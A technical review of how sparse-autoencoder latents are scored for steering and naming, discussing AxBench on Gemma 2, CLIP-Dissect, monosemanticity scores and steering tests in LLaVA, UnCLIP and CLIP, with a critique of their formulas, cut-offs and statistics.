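A user who steers a model toward a concept wants a readable answer that responds to the request and includes that concept. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests for all three. It covers two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, where language models wrote most of the descriptions from text that activates each latent.

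For each concept in AxBench, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a standard set of user requests. The model answered each one at 14 different steering factors, writing up to 128 tokens each time. They used five of the instructions to choose the best factor for that concept and the other five to compute the score. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench differently, as using one factor for all latents.

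A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer three times with separate prompts, giving 0, 1 or 2 each time:

- The concept rating is for how fully the answer incorporates the concept.
- The instruction rating is for how closely the answer relates to the request.
- The fluency rating is for how natural the text is.

Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt that covered everything, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model can otherwise score well with incoherent fragments that relate to both the concept and the request.

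If the ratings are C, I and F, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so even a fluent answer that follows the instruction perfectly scores 0 if the concept is missing. In one sample, the request was to explain natural selection, and the concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. Steered with an SAE latent at factor 4, the model wrote "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described it as if it were a well-attended event. The judge gave this answer 2 for fluency and 1 each for the concept and the instruction, so its score is 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2. When a prompt asked for the same concept instead, the model's answer received 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other ratings, which gives 1.5. A third method produced gibberish with some happy words in it,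 and the judge gave it 1, 0 and 0. Its ordinary average would be 0.33, but its harmonic mean is 0.

An answer can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since every answer without a zero rating scores at least 1, an average of 0.19 means that at most 19% of answers had no zero rating.

Wu and colleagues compared editing SAE latents with several other ways of adding a concept to the model's answers. The table gives average scores for the larger model, Gemma-2-9B.

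| Method | How it adds the concept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights on answers that contain the concept | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from labelled examples, for both detecting and steering | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | Adds the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
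| SAE | Adds the decoder direction of the latent with the matching description | 0.191 | 0.140 |

By the reasoning above, at least 54% of the prompted answers avoided a zero, compared with at most 19% of those produced with SAE steering. Prompting scores also rose greatly with model size, from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B, while SAE scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because these models were trained to follow instructions. That matters for judging how well a latent captures a concept, but much less if the aim is to control a model's output.

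The AxBench paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is true of prompting by a wide margin, but less clearly true of simple methods that, like the SAE, steer by adding a vector. Difference-in-means clearly beat the SAE at layer 20, but at layer 31 it won only 52% of their comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. A linear probe and principal component analysis, two other simple ways of finding a direction, scored lower than the SAE at both layers.

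A low steering score for an SAE latent could mean that the latent doesn't steer or that its description is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result, since Neuronpedia's tend to name particular words and miss more abstract patterns. To correct for this, they used labelled examples to find, for each concept, the latent whose activation best separated text with the concept from text without it. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection at layer 20 rose from 0.63 to 0.92. But the new latents were no better at making the model write about their concepts, with steering scores of 0.186 at layer 20 and 0.143 at layer 31. Wrong descriptions of what activates the latents are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low steering scores.

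### What the scores leave out

The output score is based on one token, so latents score higher when their effect is concentrated in a single word. Suppose an edit raises ten words about crime to a probability of 9% each. The model will then almost certainly write about crime, but the output score is only about 0.09. A latent can also score well by promoting a word far down its list. One latent has "contact" at the top of its list and an output score of 0.22, but when Arad and colleagues steered with it, the model wrote repeatedly about "lenses". This counted as a success because "lenses" was also on the list, but it would not be a success for someone who wanted text about contacting people.

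A high output score also does not guarantee readable text. The score uses a factor of 10, while the best factors for the crime, profile and activism latents were between 1.6 and 6. A latent can therefore score highly for an effect that appears only when the edit is strong enough to cause repetition.

Both problems come partly from relying on one prompt and one edit, so Arad and colleagues checked the output score against longer text. They had the model continue 50 neutral openings, such as "Studies indicate that" and "Once upon a time," at 12 factors. They scored each latent by the average number of promoted tokens in its continuations, and latents with high output scores did better on this test too. To choose each latent's factor, they weighed this count against perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text. Low perplexity doesn't rule out repetition, because the next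 word in "hair hair hair" is easy to predict. This is one reason to exclude factors that produce too many promoted tokens, and they discarded any that averaged more than three per continuation. The test also uses the same list of tokens as the output score, so a bad list would affect both.

AxBench uses realistic requests and doesn't depend on a list of tokens, but it scores each latent on only five answers. That is enough to compare methods over 500 concepts, but it is weak evidence that one particular latent steers and another doesn't. If just one of the five answers went from having a zero rating to having none, the latent's average would rise by at least 0.2, which is more than the average SAE score.

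The judge adds further uncertainty. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that matched the concept, or came close to it, but that the judge rated 0 for concept. Because the score is a harmonic mean, one such mistake makes the whole score 0. In a small trial, Danish university students gave somewhat more generous ratings than GPT-4o-mini on some of the scales, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another. Wu and colleagues include an answer about sunshine, picnics and laughter as an example of steering so strong that the text no longer relates to the request, which was about natural selection. Yet the answer is rated 0 for the concept, which was positive sentiment, and 2 for relating to the request. The sample before it has the same ratings, so the mismatch may be a copying error.

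Small changes in procedure can also shift the results as much as a new method. When Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE test on Gemma-2-9B without selecting better latents, they obtained 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with the original 0.191 and 0.140. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain the difference. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and chose the steering factor by counting tokens.

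Another likely cause is the order of the calculation. Arad and colleagues average each rating over the five answers and then take the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench, as Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Suppose one fluent answer includes the concept but ignores the request, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2. Another follows the request but leaves out the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Each answer scores 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2, although neither answer both includes the concept and follows the request. Averaging first can never give a lower score than averaging last. Arad and colleagues nevertheless compare their own SAE scores, which rise further when they keep only latents with high output scores, with the original AxBench scores for LoRA and the other methods. Some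 of the SAEs' apparent catching up with those methods may therefore come from the change in procedure.

None of these tests measures side effects well. Wu and colleagues found that a higher steering factor lowered the instruction rating for every method that steers with a vector. In the earlier layers, the concept rating also fell once the factor was high enough. But the instruction rating covers only whether the answer is on topic, and the judge's prompt tells it to ignore how informative the answer is, so an answer can get the facts wrong and still receive full marks. For example, the account of natural selection as a successful event listed "participation" and "engagement" among its core principles, yet it scored 1.2, above the average for prompting.

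The tests also don't measure how steering affects the model's behaviour on tasks where the concept is irrelevant, such as arithmetic or refusing a dangerous request. Jørgensen and Hansen, who are more optimistic about SAE steering than Wu and colleagues, still describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in products for that reason. Measuring the damage would require running the steered and unedited models on unrelated tasks with known answers and comparing their results.

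## Scoring naming and steering in vision-language models

An explainer can read the passages on which a language model's latent fires, but a latent in a vision encoder fires on parts of images. Researchers usually connect such a latent to words using CLIP, which has a text encoder and the image encoder that LLaVA uses. Training the two encoders together on captioned images gave matching images and texts similar vectors, or embeddings. The dot product of an image's embedding and a text's embedding measures how well the text fits the image.

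### Naming a latent with CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes a way to name the neurons of any vision network, and Kulkarni and colleagues apply it to SAE latents. The method uses a set of probe images, which need no labels, and any list of words as candidate concepts.

1. CLIP embeds every image and every concept. The dot product of image i with concept m goes into row i and column m of a matrix, so each column records how well one concept fits each image.
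2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researcher records how strongly the latent fires on each one, averaged over positions in the image.
3. A matching function compares the latent's activations with every column of the matrix. The latent takes the name of the best-matching concept, and the value of that match is its CLIP-Dissect score.

The choice of matching function makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. With 1,000 class names to choose from, cosine similarity matched 16% of neurons to the correct name, probably because it overweights images that barely activate the neuron. Soft weighted pointwise mutual information (soft WPMI) matched 95% correctly.

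Soft WPMI first converts each row of the matrix into probabilities. Let $p(t \mid x)$ be the probability that CLIP assigns to concept t if it has to choose one concept from the list for image x. Let $w_x$ be the probability that x is a true example of whatever the latent detects. With Oikarinen and Weng's settings, the score of concept t is

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_x \ln\big(1 - w_x\,(1 - p(t \mid x))\big) \;-\; \ln \bar{p}(t)$$

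The sum measures how well the concept fits the latent's images. The other term, $\bar{p}(t)$, is the concept's average fit to all the latents in the layer. Subtracting its logarithm means a vague word that fits every latent equally well gains nothing.

The weight $w_x$ is 0.998 for the image that activates the latent most, falls steadily to 0.97 for the 100th image, and is 0 for all others. The function is "soft" because no weight reaches 1. An image with weight 1 and no trace of the concept would add ln 0, or minus infinity, to the sum and rule the concept out by itself. With these weights, an image with no trace of the concept lowers the sum by 6.2 if it ranks first and by 3.5 if it ranks 100th.

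These weights include only the top 100 images, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe the method as aggregating activations across all images. The score therefore has the same bias as language-model scores based on top activations. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely, they found that the names fitted images from the top 0.1% of a neuron's activations quite well, but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1% and 5%.

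The score also depends on things other than the latent. Adding more dog latents to a dictionary would raise the average fit of "dog" and so lower the scores of the existing dog latents. When Kulkarni and colleagues scored the same SAE with seven different CLIP-like models, the average score ranged from 0.154 to 0.220.

### How good the names are

Oikarinen and Weng had people rate the names of hidden neurons in two image classifiers. Each rater saw the ten images that most activated a neuron and said how much they agreed with its name. The average rating was 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.61 for random names.

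They used a smaller set of ratings to choose a cutoff score of 0.16 for calling a neuron interpretable. Names above the cutoff were rated 0.75 on average, where 1 means that most of the images match and 0 that most do not. Names below it were still rated 0.53, so the cutoff separates good names from bad ones only loosely. By this standard, 70% of neurons in one network and 78% in the other were interpretable. The cutoff is hard to apply to SAEs because Kulkarni and colleagues' average latent would fall just below it with one version of CLIP and well above it with another.

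Some errors arise because CLIP compares the concept with the whole image rather than the part where the neuron fires, so it can't easily separate what activates a neuron from what usually appears alongside it. Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron that probably detects blue but was named "underwater", and one that probably detects stripes but was named "zebra". CLIP-Dissect completely missed a neuron that fires on white backgrounds.

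A name can refer to something that appears in none of the probe images. Using a set of photographs without any birds, the method correctly named 22 of 59 bird-species neurons. It named two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because both the classifier and CLIP represent these images similarly to herons. This is useful when the probe set is incomplete, but a person checking the images behind a name may find none that show the thing named.

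A model can instead write the description freely. MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) learned from people's captions for sets of images that strongly activate a neuron, and it writes a caption for each new neuron. Its captions tend to be too general, such as "vehicles" for a neuron that fires on buses. On neurons with a known class, Oikarinen and Weng measured how similar in meaning each description was to the class name. MILAN averaged 0.28, while CLIP-Dissect, choosing from 20,000 common words, averaged 0.53. CLIP-Dissect took under 4 minutes to name the neurons in five layers, and MILAN took 55 minutes.

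Those results come from the paper that introduced CLIP-Dissect, and current multimodal models write much better captions than MILAN did, so the comparison is weak evidence about model-written descriptions today. CLIP-Dissect is still more practical for very large dictionaries because it produces a name and a score in one step, while a free description must be checked separately.

### How many concepts a dictionary covers

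Users can also use CLIP-Dissect to check whether an SAE has a latent for each concept they care about. Kulkarni and colleagues tried five concept lists on their SAE of 65,536 latents and counted how many concepts CLIP-Dissect assigned as a name to at least one latent.

| Concept list | Concepts | Assigned to a latent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden, a set of visual attributes and objects | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96% |
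| VLG-CBM, related to ImageNet | 4,729 | 3,445 | 73% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 1,857 | 62% |
| DECIDER, related to ImageNet | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55% |
| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28% |

Coverage falls from 96.3% of Broden to 28.0% of the 20,000 common words. Kulkarni and colleagues stress the results on the two ImageNet-related lists, because the SAE was trained on ImageNet photographs and still missed 27% to 45% of the concepts. They conclude that users can't rely on an unsupervised SAE to contain the concepts they want.

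The counts only roughly show what the SAE represents. Each latent receives only one name, so if "car" narrowly beats "automobile" on every latent that fires on cars, "automobile" counts as missing. Coverage looks worse than it is for long lists, which contain more near-synonyms, and for lists of common English words, many of which no photograph could show.

High coverage isn't conclusive either. CLIP-Dissect names every latent, however poor the match, and Kulkarni and colleagues mention no minimum score. If names were assigned at random, 65,536 latents would cover practically all of Broden and about 96% of the 20,000 words. So the Broden figure doesn't show that the SAE has a good latent for nearly every concept on the list. A count that required a minimum score and grouped synonyms would be more informative.

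### Scoring a latent without naming it

Checking whether a latent responds to one kind of thing does not require a concept list. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monosemanticity score for this, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other.

They rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Call the result $\tilde{a}_n$ for image n. A separate image encoder, DINOv2, embeds the images, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images n and m. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

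$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n\,\tilde{a}_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n\,\tilde{a}_m}$$

The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. With that formula, a score could reach 1.00, the highest the paper reports, only if every image activated the latent fully. The reported scores therefore presumably come from dividing by the total weight.

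Suppose a latent has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of koalas, 0.1 on a photograph of a lorry, and 0 on everything else. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the lorry. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, and the score is 0.75. If the lorry activated the latent at 0.8 instead, the score would fall to 0.39.

Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement in 1,000 questions. For each, three people saw the top 16 images for each of two units (SAE latents or raw neurons) and chose the set that looked more focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56%, barely above chance, when the units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

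In Pach and colleagues' widest Matryoshka SAE on layer 22 of CLIP, the average score was 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two latents picked at random will often differ by less than 0.2. For differences that small, people agreed with the score in 56% to 66% of cases. The score is good at distinguishing very focused latents from unfocused ones, but it is a weak guide to which of two ordinary latents is more focused.

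Raw CLIP neurons score far lower, at about 0.01, and even the best neuron scores no higher. Pach and colleagues attribute this to polysemanticity, but the formula probably contributes too. A raw neuron has a value for every image, and most of these values are well above 0 after rescaling. Suppose a neuron has a value of 1 on 50 koala photographs and 0.5 on the other 49,950 images in the test. Pairs of koala photographs account for less than 0.001% of the total weight, so the neuron scores about the same as one with no preference. A latent with a value of 1 on the same 50 photographs and 0 on all the others would get a high score. Some of the gap between neurons and latents may therefore come from sparsity rather than from differences between their strongest images.

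The scale also depends on the encoder used to compare the images. Raw neurons score 0.01 on average with DINOv2 but 0.48 with a version of CLIP, so a score is hard to interpret without the raw neurons' score from the same encoder.

A latent's monosemanticity score does not determine whether the latent can be named. A latent that fires on anything red is easy to name, but it would score low because red cars, tomatoes and dresses have little else in common. A latent that fires on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, although two photographs are too few to establish what it detects.

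### Steering with a white image

Pach and colleagues also devised the steering test that Kulkarni and colleagues later adapted. They gave LLaVA a plain white image, asked what it showed, and required a one-word answer. While the model processed the image, they set one latent to 100. They then used CLIP to compare the answer with the 16 images that most activate that latent.

Across 1,000 latents, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet photographs average 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones. Steering moved the average similarity from about a quarter of the way up this range to about three-quarters. A test of ten latents gave almost the same result with ordinary photographs in place of the white image.

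Kulkarni and colleagues keep the white image and the one-word question but compare the answer with the latent's name. They set the chosen latent to 50 on every image token (the vector for one patch of the image). They then embed LLaVA's answer and the latent's CLIP-Dissect name with a sentence-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The steerability score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

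In the white-image version, the other latents keep the values they have for a white image. In the *unit-vector* version, Kulkarni and colleagues set all other latents to 0, so that for each token i LLaVA receives only

$$\tilde{x}_i = b_{dec} + 50\,d_j$$

Every token is then identical, and LLaVA receives no information about the original image. This isolates the latent's decoder direction, but it gives the language model an input unlike any real photograph. The two versions have almost the same average score, 0.203 with the white image and 0.198 without it.

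Some latents steered LLaVA exactly as their names suggest. Raising "lake" made it answer "lake", and raising "bathroom" made it answer "bathroom". Others did not match their names, such as "chocolate syrup", which produced "cookie", and "toiletries", which produced "strawberry". Because the score is a graded similarity, "cookie" gets partial credit. But sentence embeddings capture relatedness better than correctness, so the score was probably fairly high when "colorful exterior" produced "interior", even though the answer is close to the opposite of the name.

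The score also doesn't account for what LLaVA would have answered without the edit. A latent named "white" could score well even if steering it had no effect, since "white" is a natural answer to a white image. All latents are steered at the same strength, although Arad and colleagues found that the best strength in a language model varies severalfold between latents. Some low scores may therefore reflect an edit that was too weak or too strong. A one-word answer can't show whether steering causes repetition or loss of fluency.

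The same kind of edit can steer an image generator. UnCLIP encodes an image with CLIP and uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to produce a new image from the encoding. Kulkarni and colleagues edit a latent in the encoder and use DINOv2 to compare the generated image with the 16 images that most activate that latent. They don't compare it with the latent's name because edited encodings sometimes produce noisy images, on which CLIP-style scores work poorly.

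The average score was about 0.65 for UnCLIP and 0.2 for LLaVA. These scores can't be compared to judge which model is easier to steer, because the UnCLIP score compares pairs of images and the LLaVA score compares pairs of texts. The criteria also differ. A latent gets a high LLaVA score if its effect matches its name, and a high UnCLIP score if its effect resembles the images that activate it, even if nobody can name what those images have in common.

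### Steering CLIP's own predictions

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measure steering without a language model or a generator. They give CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words and turn its match between an image and each word into probabilities that add up to 1. They then set one latent to a high value at every position in the image and record how the probabilities change. If $P_v$ and $\tilde{P}_v$ are the probabilities of word v before and after the edit, the steerability of the latent is

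$$S = \sum_v \operatorname{mean}\big[(\tilde{P}_v - P_v)^2\big]$$

where the mean is over images.

If the edit moves all the probability to a single word that CLIP had given a low probability, S is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n such words, each contributes $1/n^2$ and S is $1/n$. Joseph and colleagues call a latent steerable if S exceeds 0.10, which is equivalent to concentrating the probability on fewer than ten words. They steer at a value of 150 because higher values had no further effect. The score therefore measures a latent's effect at its limit and indicates little about the effect of a moderate edit.

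In the last layer examined, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents (11%) passed. About 100 of these were "perfectly" steerable, with nearly all the probability on one word. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of latents typically passed.

A similar share of raw neurons passed, so a latent picked at random is no more likely than a neuron to steer CLIP. The SAE's advantage is its size. Joseph and colleagues sampled a quarter of the latents and a quarter of the neurons in one layer. The latents could steer CLIP toward about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the neurons toward about 50. But the layer has 768 neurons and the SAE has 49,152 latents, so the sample had 64 times as many latents as neurons, and those latents could steer CLIP toward only 11 times as many words.

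Unlike the LLaVA score, S doesn't depend on an assigned name, so naming errors don't affect it. But this also means that a steerable latent need not have a coherent effect. Joseph and colleagues point out that a latent could promote "carrot" and "organization" equally and still count as steerable. Such a latent would score 0.5. A latent that spread the probability evenly over a dozen words about helicopters would have a clearer meaning, but it would score 0.08 and not count as steerable.

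The vocabulary also causes errors. One latent promoted several words, including "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", with no single word dominating. Joseph and colleagues suspect that the concept it represents was not among the 5,000 words.

They also tested whether removing latents could correct CLIP's mistakes. In one experiment, blond hair misled CLIP when it classified celebrity photographs by gender. Ablating latents that were more active on photographs of people with blond hair raised accuracy for the group that CLIP classified worst from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers. Ablating neurons chosen in the same way did not improve accuracy in those layers.

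In another experiment, each photograph had a misleading word added to it, such as "tiger" on a picture of something else. Ablating 495 latents that respond to such text raised accuracy on three benchmarks, in the best case from 54% to 79%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.7 percentage points. In both experiments, Joseph and colleagues chose the latents by what activates them, without using S. The results are evidence that what a latent responds to can be a good guide to the effect of removing it, but they don't test whether S identifies useful latents.

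### A wrong name affects both scores

Kulkarni and colleagues use the CLIP-Dissect name as the target of their LLaVA steering test, so a naming error also affects the steering score. For example, if a latent detects stripes but is named "zebra", raising it may correctly make LLaVA answer "stripes", yet the latent gets only partial credit. If the concept list contains nothing close to what the latent detects, the match is poor and the steering target is wrong, so the naming and steering scores will usually both be low whatever the latent does.

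Errors like this make the two scores rise and fall together, so they can make naming and steering look more closely connected than they are. They can also distort any count of latents that pass both tests.

The choice of concept list may already have affected the reported averages. Kulkarni and colleagues report average white-image scores of 0.232 and 0.203 in two analyses of what appears to be the same SAE. The first analysis takes its names from Broden, and the second accompanies experiments that use a longer list.

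Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on CLIP-Dissect assigning accurate names. One way to estimate how much inaccurate names lower the steering scores would be to rename the poorly named latents and score the same LLaVA answers again. Wu and colleagues tried something similar for language models by finding a better latent for each concept, and steering barely improved. Kulkarni and colleagues report no such test for LLaVA, so it is unclear how many of their low steering scores come from bad names. Also scoring each answer against the latent's top images, as Pach and colleagues do, would help identify latents that steer consistently but have the wrong name.

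### The same concept in two downstream models

An edit to the vision encoder affects the output only through the downstream model, so Kulkarni and colleagues checked whether concepts that steer LLaVA well also steer UnCLIP well. Across 1,329 concepts present in both systems, the correlation between the two steerability scores was 0.06. They conclude that steerability depends largely on the downstream model and task.

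That conclusion is plausible, but several other differences could also have lowered the correlation. LLaVA and UnCLIP use different versions of CLIP and read from different layers, so each needed its own dictionary. The LLaVA score compares a word with a name, while the UnCLIP score compares images. The 1,329 units also differed from ordinary SAE latents because Kulkarni and colleagues had added them in a "concept bottleneck" and trained each one to match a given concept. Random variation in either score would lower the correlation further, and a score based on a single one-word answer per concept could vary a lot.

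Because the correlation is low, researchers can't assume that a concept's steerability score in one system will hold in another. The correlation can't establish how much a given latent's effect depends on the downstream model alone. Measuring that would require keeping the encoder and the SAE fixed and changing only the language model that receives their output.

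## How many latents pass one test, both or neither

Kulkarni and colleagues counted how many of the 65,536 latents in their CLIP SAE were interpretable, steerable, both or neither. They called a latent interpretable if its CLIP-Dissect score was above the dictionary's average, and steerable if its score for steering LLaVA was above average. By this standard, 36.26% of latents were neither, 19.87% were only interpretable, 25.03% were only steerable, and 18.84% were both.

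The share of latents that pass both tests (18.84%) depends heavily on where the cut-offs lie, and nearly as many would pass both if naming and steering were unrelated. The figure therefore doesn't show that fewer than one latent in five is useful.

### The same count in three systems

Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the count for the image generator UnCLIP and for LLaVA-MORE, a LLaVA variant that here uses DINOv2 as its vision encoder and Gemma 2 9B as its language model. Each system has its own SAE of the same size.

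| System | Neither | Only interpretable | Only steerable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 36.26% (23,763) | 19.87% (13,022) | 25.03% (16,403) | 18.84% (12,348) |
| LLaVA-MORE with DINOv2 | 33.07% (21,675) | 23.35% (15,304) | 23.75% (15,565) | 19.82% (12,992) |
| UnCLIP | 30.84% (20,209) | 14.53% (9,517) | 42.76% (28,022) | 11.88% (7,788) |

They conclude that only 12% to 20% of latents are useful for both purposes, and that the vast majority are "not directly useful" for tasks such as explanation or control. The counts don't fully support the second conclusion, because a latent that is only interpretable can still help explain what an encoder has detected, and one that is only steerable can still be used to control the output. In the CLIP dictionary, 64% of latents pass at least one of the tests.

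### What the cut-offs decide

The cut-offs are averages, so "low" means "below average", and some latents must score low however good the SAE is. If every latent's scores doubled, the averages would double too, and the table would stay the same. The split therefore can't show whether an SAE is good, or whether one SAE is better than another.

The cut-offs also limit how many latents can pass both tests. In the CLIP dictionary, 38.7% of latents have above-average naming scores, so at most 38.7% could pass both tests, even if all of them steered LLaVA well. If half the latents scored above average on each test and the two scores were unrelated, each of the four groups would hold 25% of the latents, which is not far from what Kulkarni and colleagues found.

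One advantage of using an average as the cut-off is that it adjusts to the scale of the scores. CLIP-Dissect scores depend on the CLIP model that computes them, so a fixed cut-off would pass far more latents with one model than with another.

Kulkarni and colleagues also used the raw neurons of the same CLIP layer as a null baseline for steering. The neurons scored 0.173 on average when used to steer LLaVA, compared with 0.232 for the SAE's latents. The researchers then counted a latent as steerable if it scored above the average neuron, and left the cut-off for naming unchanged.

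| Group | Steering cut-off 0.232 (average latent) | Steering cut-off 0.173 (average neuron) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36.26% | 17.86% |
| Only interpretable | 19.87% | 9.58% |
| Only steerable | 25.03% | 43.42% |
| Both | 18.84% | 29.14% |

Lowering the cut-off by 0.059 halved the share of latents that fail both tests and raised the share that pass both by more than half. About 29% of the dictionary's latents fall between the two cut-offs, so whether they count as steerable depends on which cut-off the researcher chooses.

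Kulkarni and colleagues argue that their original claim survives because 29% is still a low proportion. Latents that pass both tests are still a minority, but now mainly because of the naming test. With the new steerability cut-off, 73% of latents count as steerable, and most latents that fail to pass both tests do so because their naming scores are below average. The naming cut-off still compares latents with one another. If it were instead set by the average neuron, and most latents were easier to name than that, the share that pass both tests could rise well above 29%, up to a limit of 73%.

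The average neuron score, 0.173, is also a low threshold. If neuron scores are spread fairly evenly around it, about half of the neurons exceed it too. A latent can also pass without making LLaVA produce its name. For someone who wants to use the dictionary, it would be better to count the latents that make LLaVA answer with the latent's name or a synonym.

### Whether nameable latents steer better

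The counts are enough to work out whether the two properties go together. In the CLIP dictionary, 25,370 latents are interpretable and 28,751 are steerable. If the properties were independent, the expected share with both would be

$$\frac{25{,}370}{65{,}536} \times \frac{28{,}751}{65{,}536} \approx 0.387 \times 0.439 \approx 0.170$$

The observed share of latents that pass both tests is 0.188, which is about 1,200 more latents than expected if the two results were independent. The table shows the same calculation for the other counts and the share of latents in each half of the dictionary that are steerable.

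| Count | Both, if independent | Both, observed | Steerable among interpretable latents | Steerable among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 17.0% | 18.8% | 48.7% | 40.8% |
| LLaVA with CLIP, neuron cut-off | 28.1% | 29.1% | 75.3% | 70.9% |
| LLaVA-MORE with DINOv2 | 18.8% | 19.8% | 45.9% | 41.8% |
| UnCLIP | 14.4% | 11.9% | 45.0% | 58.1% |

In a dictionary this large, an excess of 1,200 latents is unlikely to be chance, but the relationship is very weak. If both scores were normally distributed, it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.12. A latent chosen because its name fits well has a 49% chance of being an above-average steerer, compared with 44% for one picked at random. Changing the steering cut-off changes the size of every group, but the relationship stays very weak.

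In UnCLIP, latents with good names are *less* likely to steer well, whereas the two LLaVA systems show a small positive relationship. Scoring may partly explain the difference. In the LLaVA test, a wrong name tends to lower both scores, so bad names could account for some or all of the positive relationship. The UnCLIP test avoids this shared error because its target is the latent's top images. The systems differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

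Random error, by contrast, makes real relationships look weaker. The LLaVA steering score, for example, is based on a single one-word answer. If half of the variation in each score were noise, an observed correlation of 0.12 would correspond to an underlying one of about 0.24. That would still be weak, but it would help someone choosing among thousands of latents.

### The latents that fail both tests

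Kulkarni and colleagues found only 4 dead latents among the 65,536 in this SAE, so nearly all of the 23,763 latents that are low on both scores fire on at least some images. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the group as "largely inactive".

They could still be inactive in the looser sense of firing rarely or weakly. But Kulkarni and colleagues also set each latent to zero by itself and measured how much worse the SAE's reconstruction became. The average increases in reconstruction loss, in millionths, were:

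- 16 for latents that fail both tests
- 11 for latents that are only steerable
- 3.9 for latents that pass both tests
- 1.4 for latents that are only interpretable

Removing a latent that is zero on nearly every image can't raise the average loss much. Latents that fail both tests must therefore contribute more to the reconstruction than the others, because they fire either more often or more strongly. Multiplying each group's average by its number of latents suggests that latents failing both tests account for about 60% of the total increase in loss. This figure is rough because the effects of removing latents aren't additive.

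A likelier explanation is that many of these latents fire on a wide range of images with no single nameable thing in common. The frequent, hard-to-interpret latents that Smith and colleagues found in language models may be similar. Firing rates for each group would help test this idea, but Kulkarni and colleagues don't report them. Either way, users can't assume these latents are useless, because simply deleting latents with low scores makes the reconstruction worse, as Kulkarni and colleagues note.

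Latents that are actually dead would distort the count far more in other types of SAE. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained two other SAEs of the same size, and 52,965 latents (81%) were dead in the TopK SAE and 56,899 (87%) in the BatchTopK SAE. Only 12,571 latents in the TopK SAE work, so at most 19% of its latents could pass both tests. Almost the same share passes both tests in the Matryoshka SAE that Kulkarni and colleagues analysed, even though nearly all of its latents work.

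### Input and output scores in Gemma 2

For language models, the nearest equivalent to this split is Arad and colleagues' comparison of input and output scores. They drew 100 latents at random from every layer of two Gemma 2 models (2,600 in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B) and plotted one score against the other. Most latents had at least one score near zero, and a few scored high on both.

Arad and colleagues report that about 60% of the latents in their sample have an output score below 0.01, though they don't divide the latents into four groups. The threshold is low, since a strong edit only has to give one promoted token a probability of about 1%. More than half of the sampled latents therefore have almost no effect on the tokens that their decoder directions seem to promote.

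Arad and colleagues report that high values of both scores rarely occur in the same latent. The plot combines latents from every layer, and typical scores change a great deal with depth, so it isn't clear evidence that the two roles exclude each other. In the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third, output scores are higher and input scores fall to near zero. Latents in the layers between tend to score low on both.

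Mixing layers like this can make two scores look mutually exclusive even if they are unrelated within every layer. Suppose 80% of latents in early layers have a high input score and 5% have a high output score, while in late layers the shares are 5% and 60%. If the scores are independent within each layer, 4% of early latents and 3% of late ones are high on both, which makes 3.5% of a sample with equal numbers of each. But 42.5% of that sample has a high input score and 32.5% has a high output score, so someone who ignored the layers would expect an overlap of about 14%.

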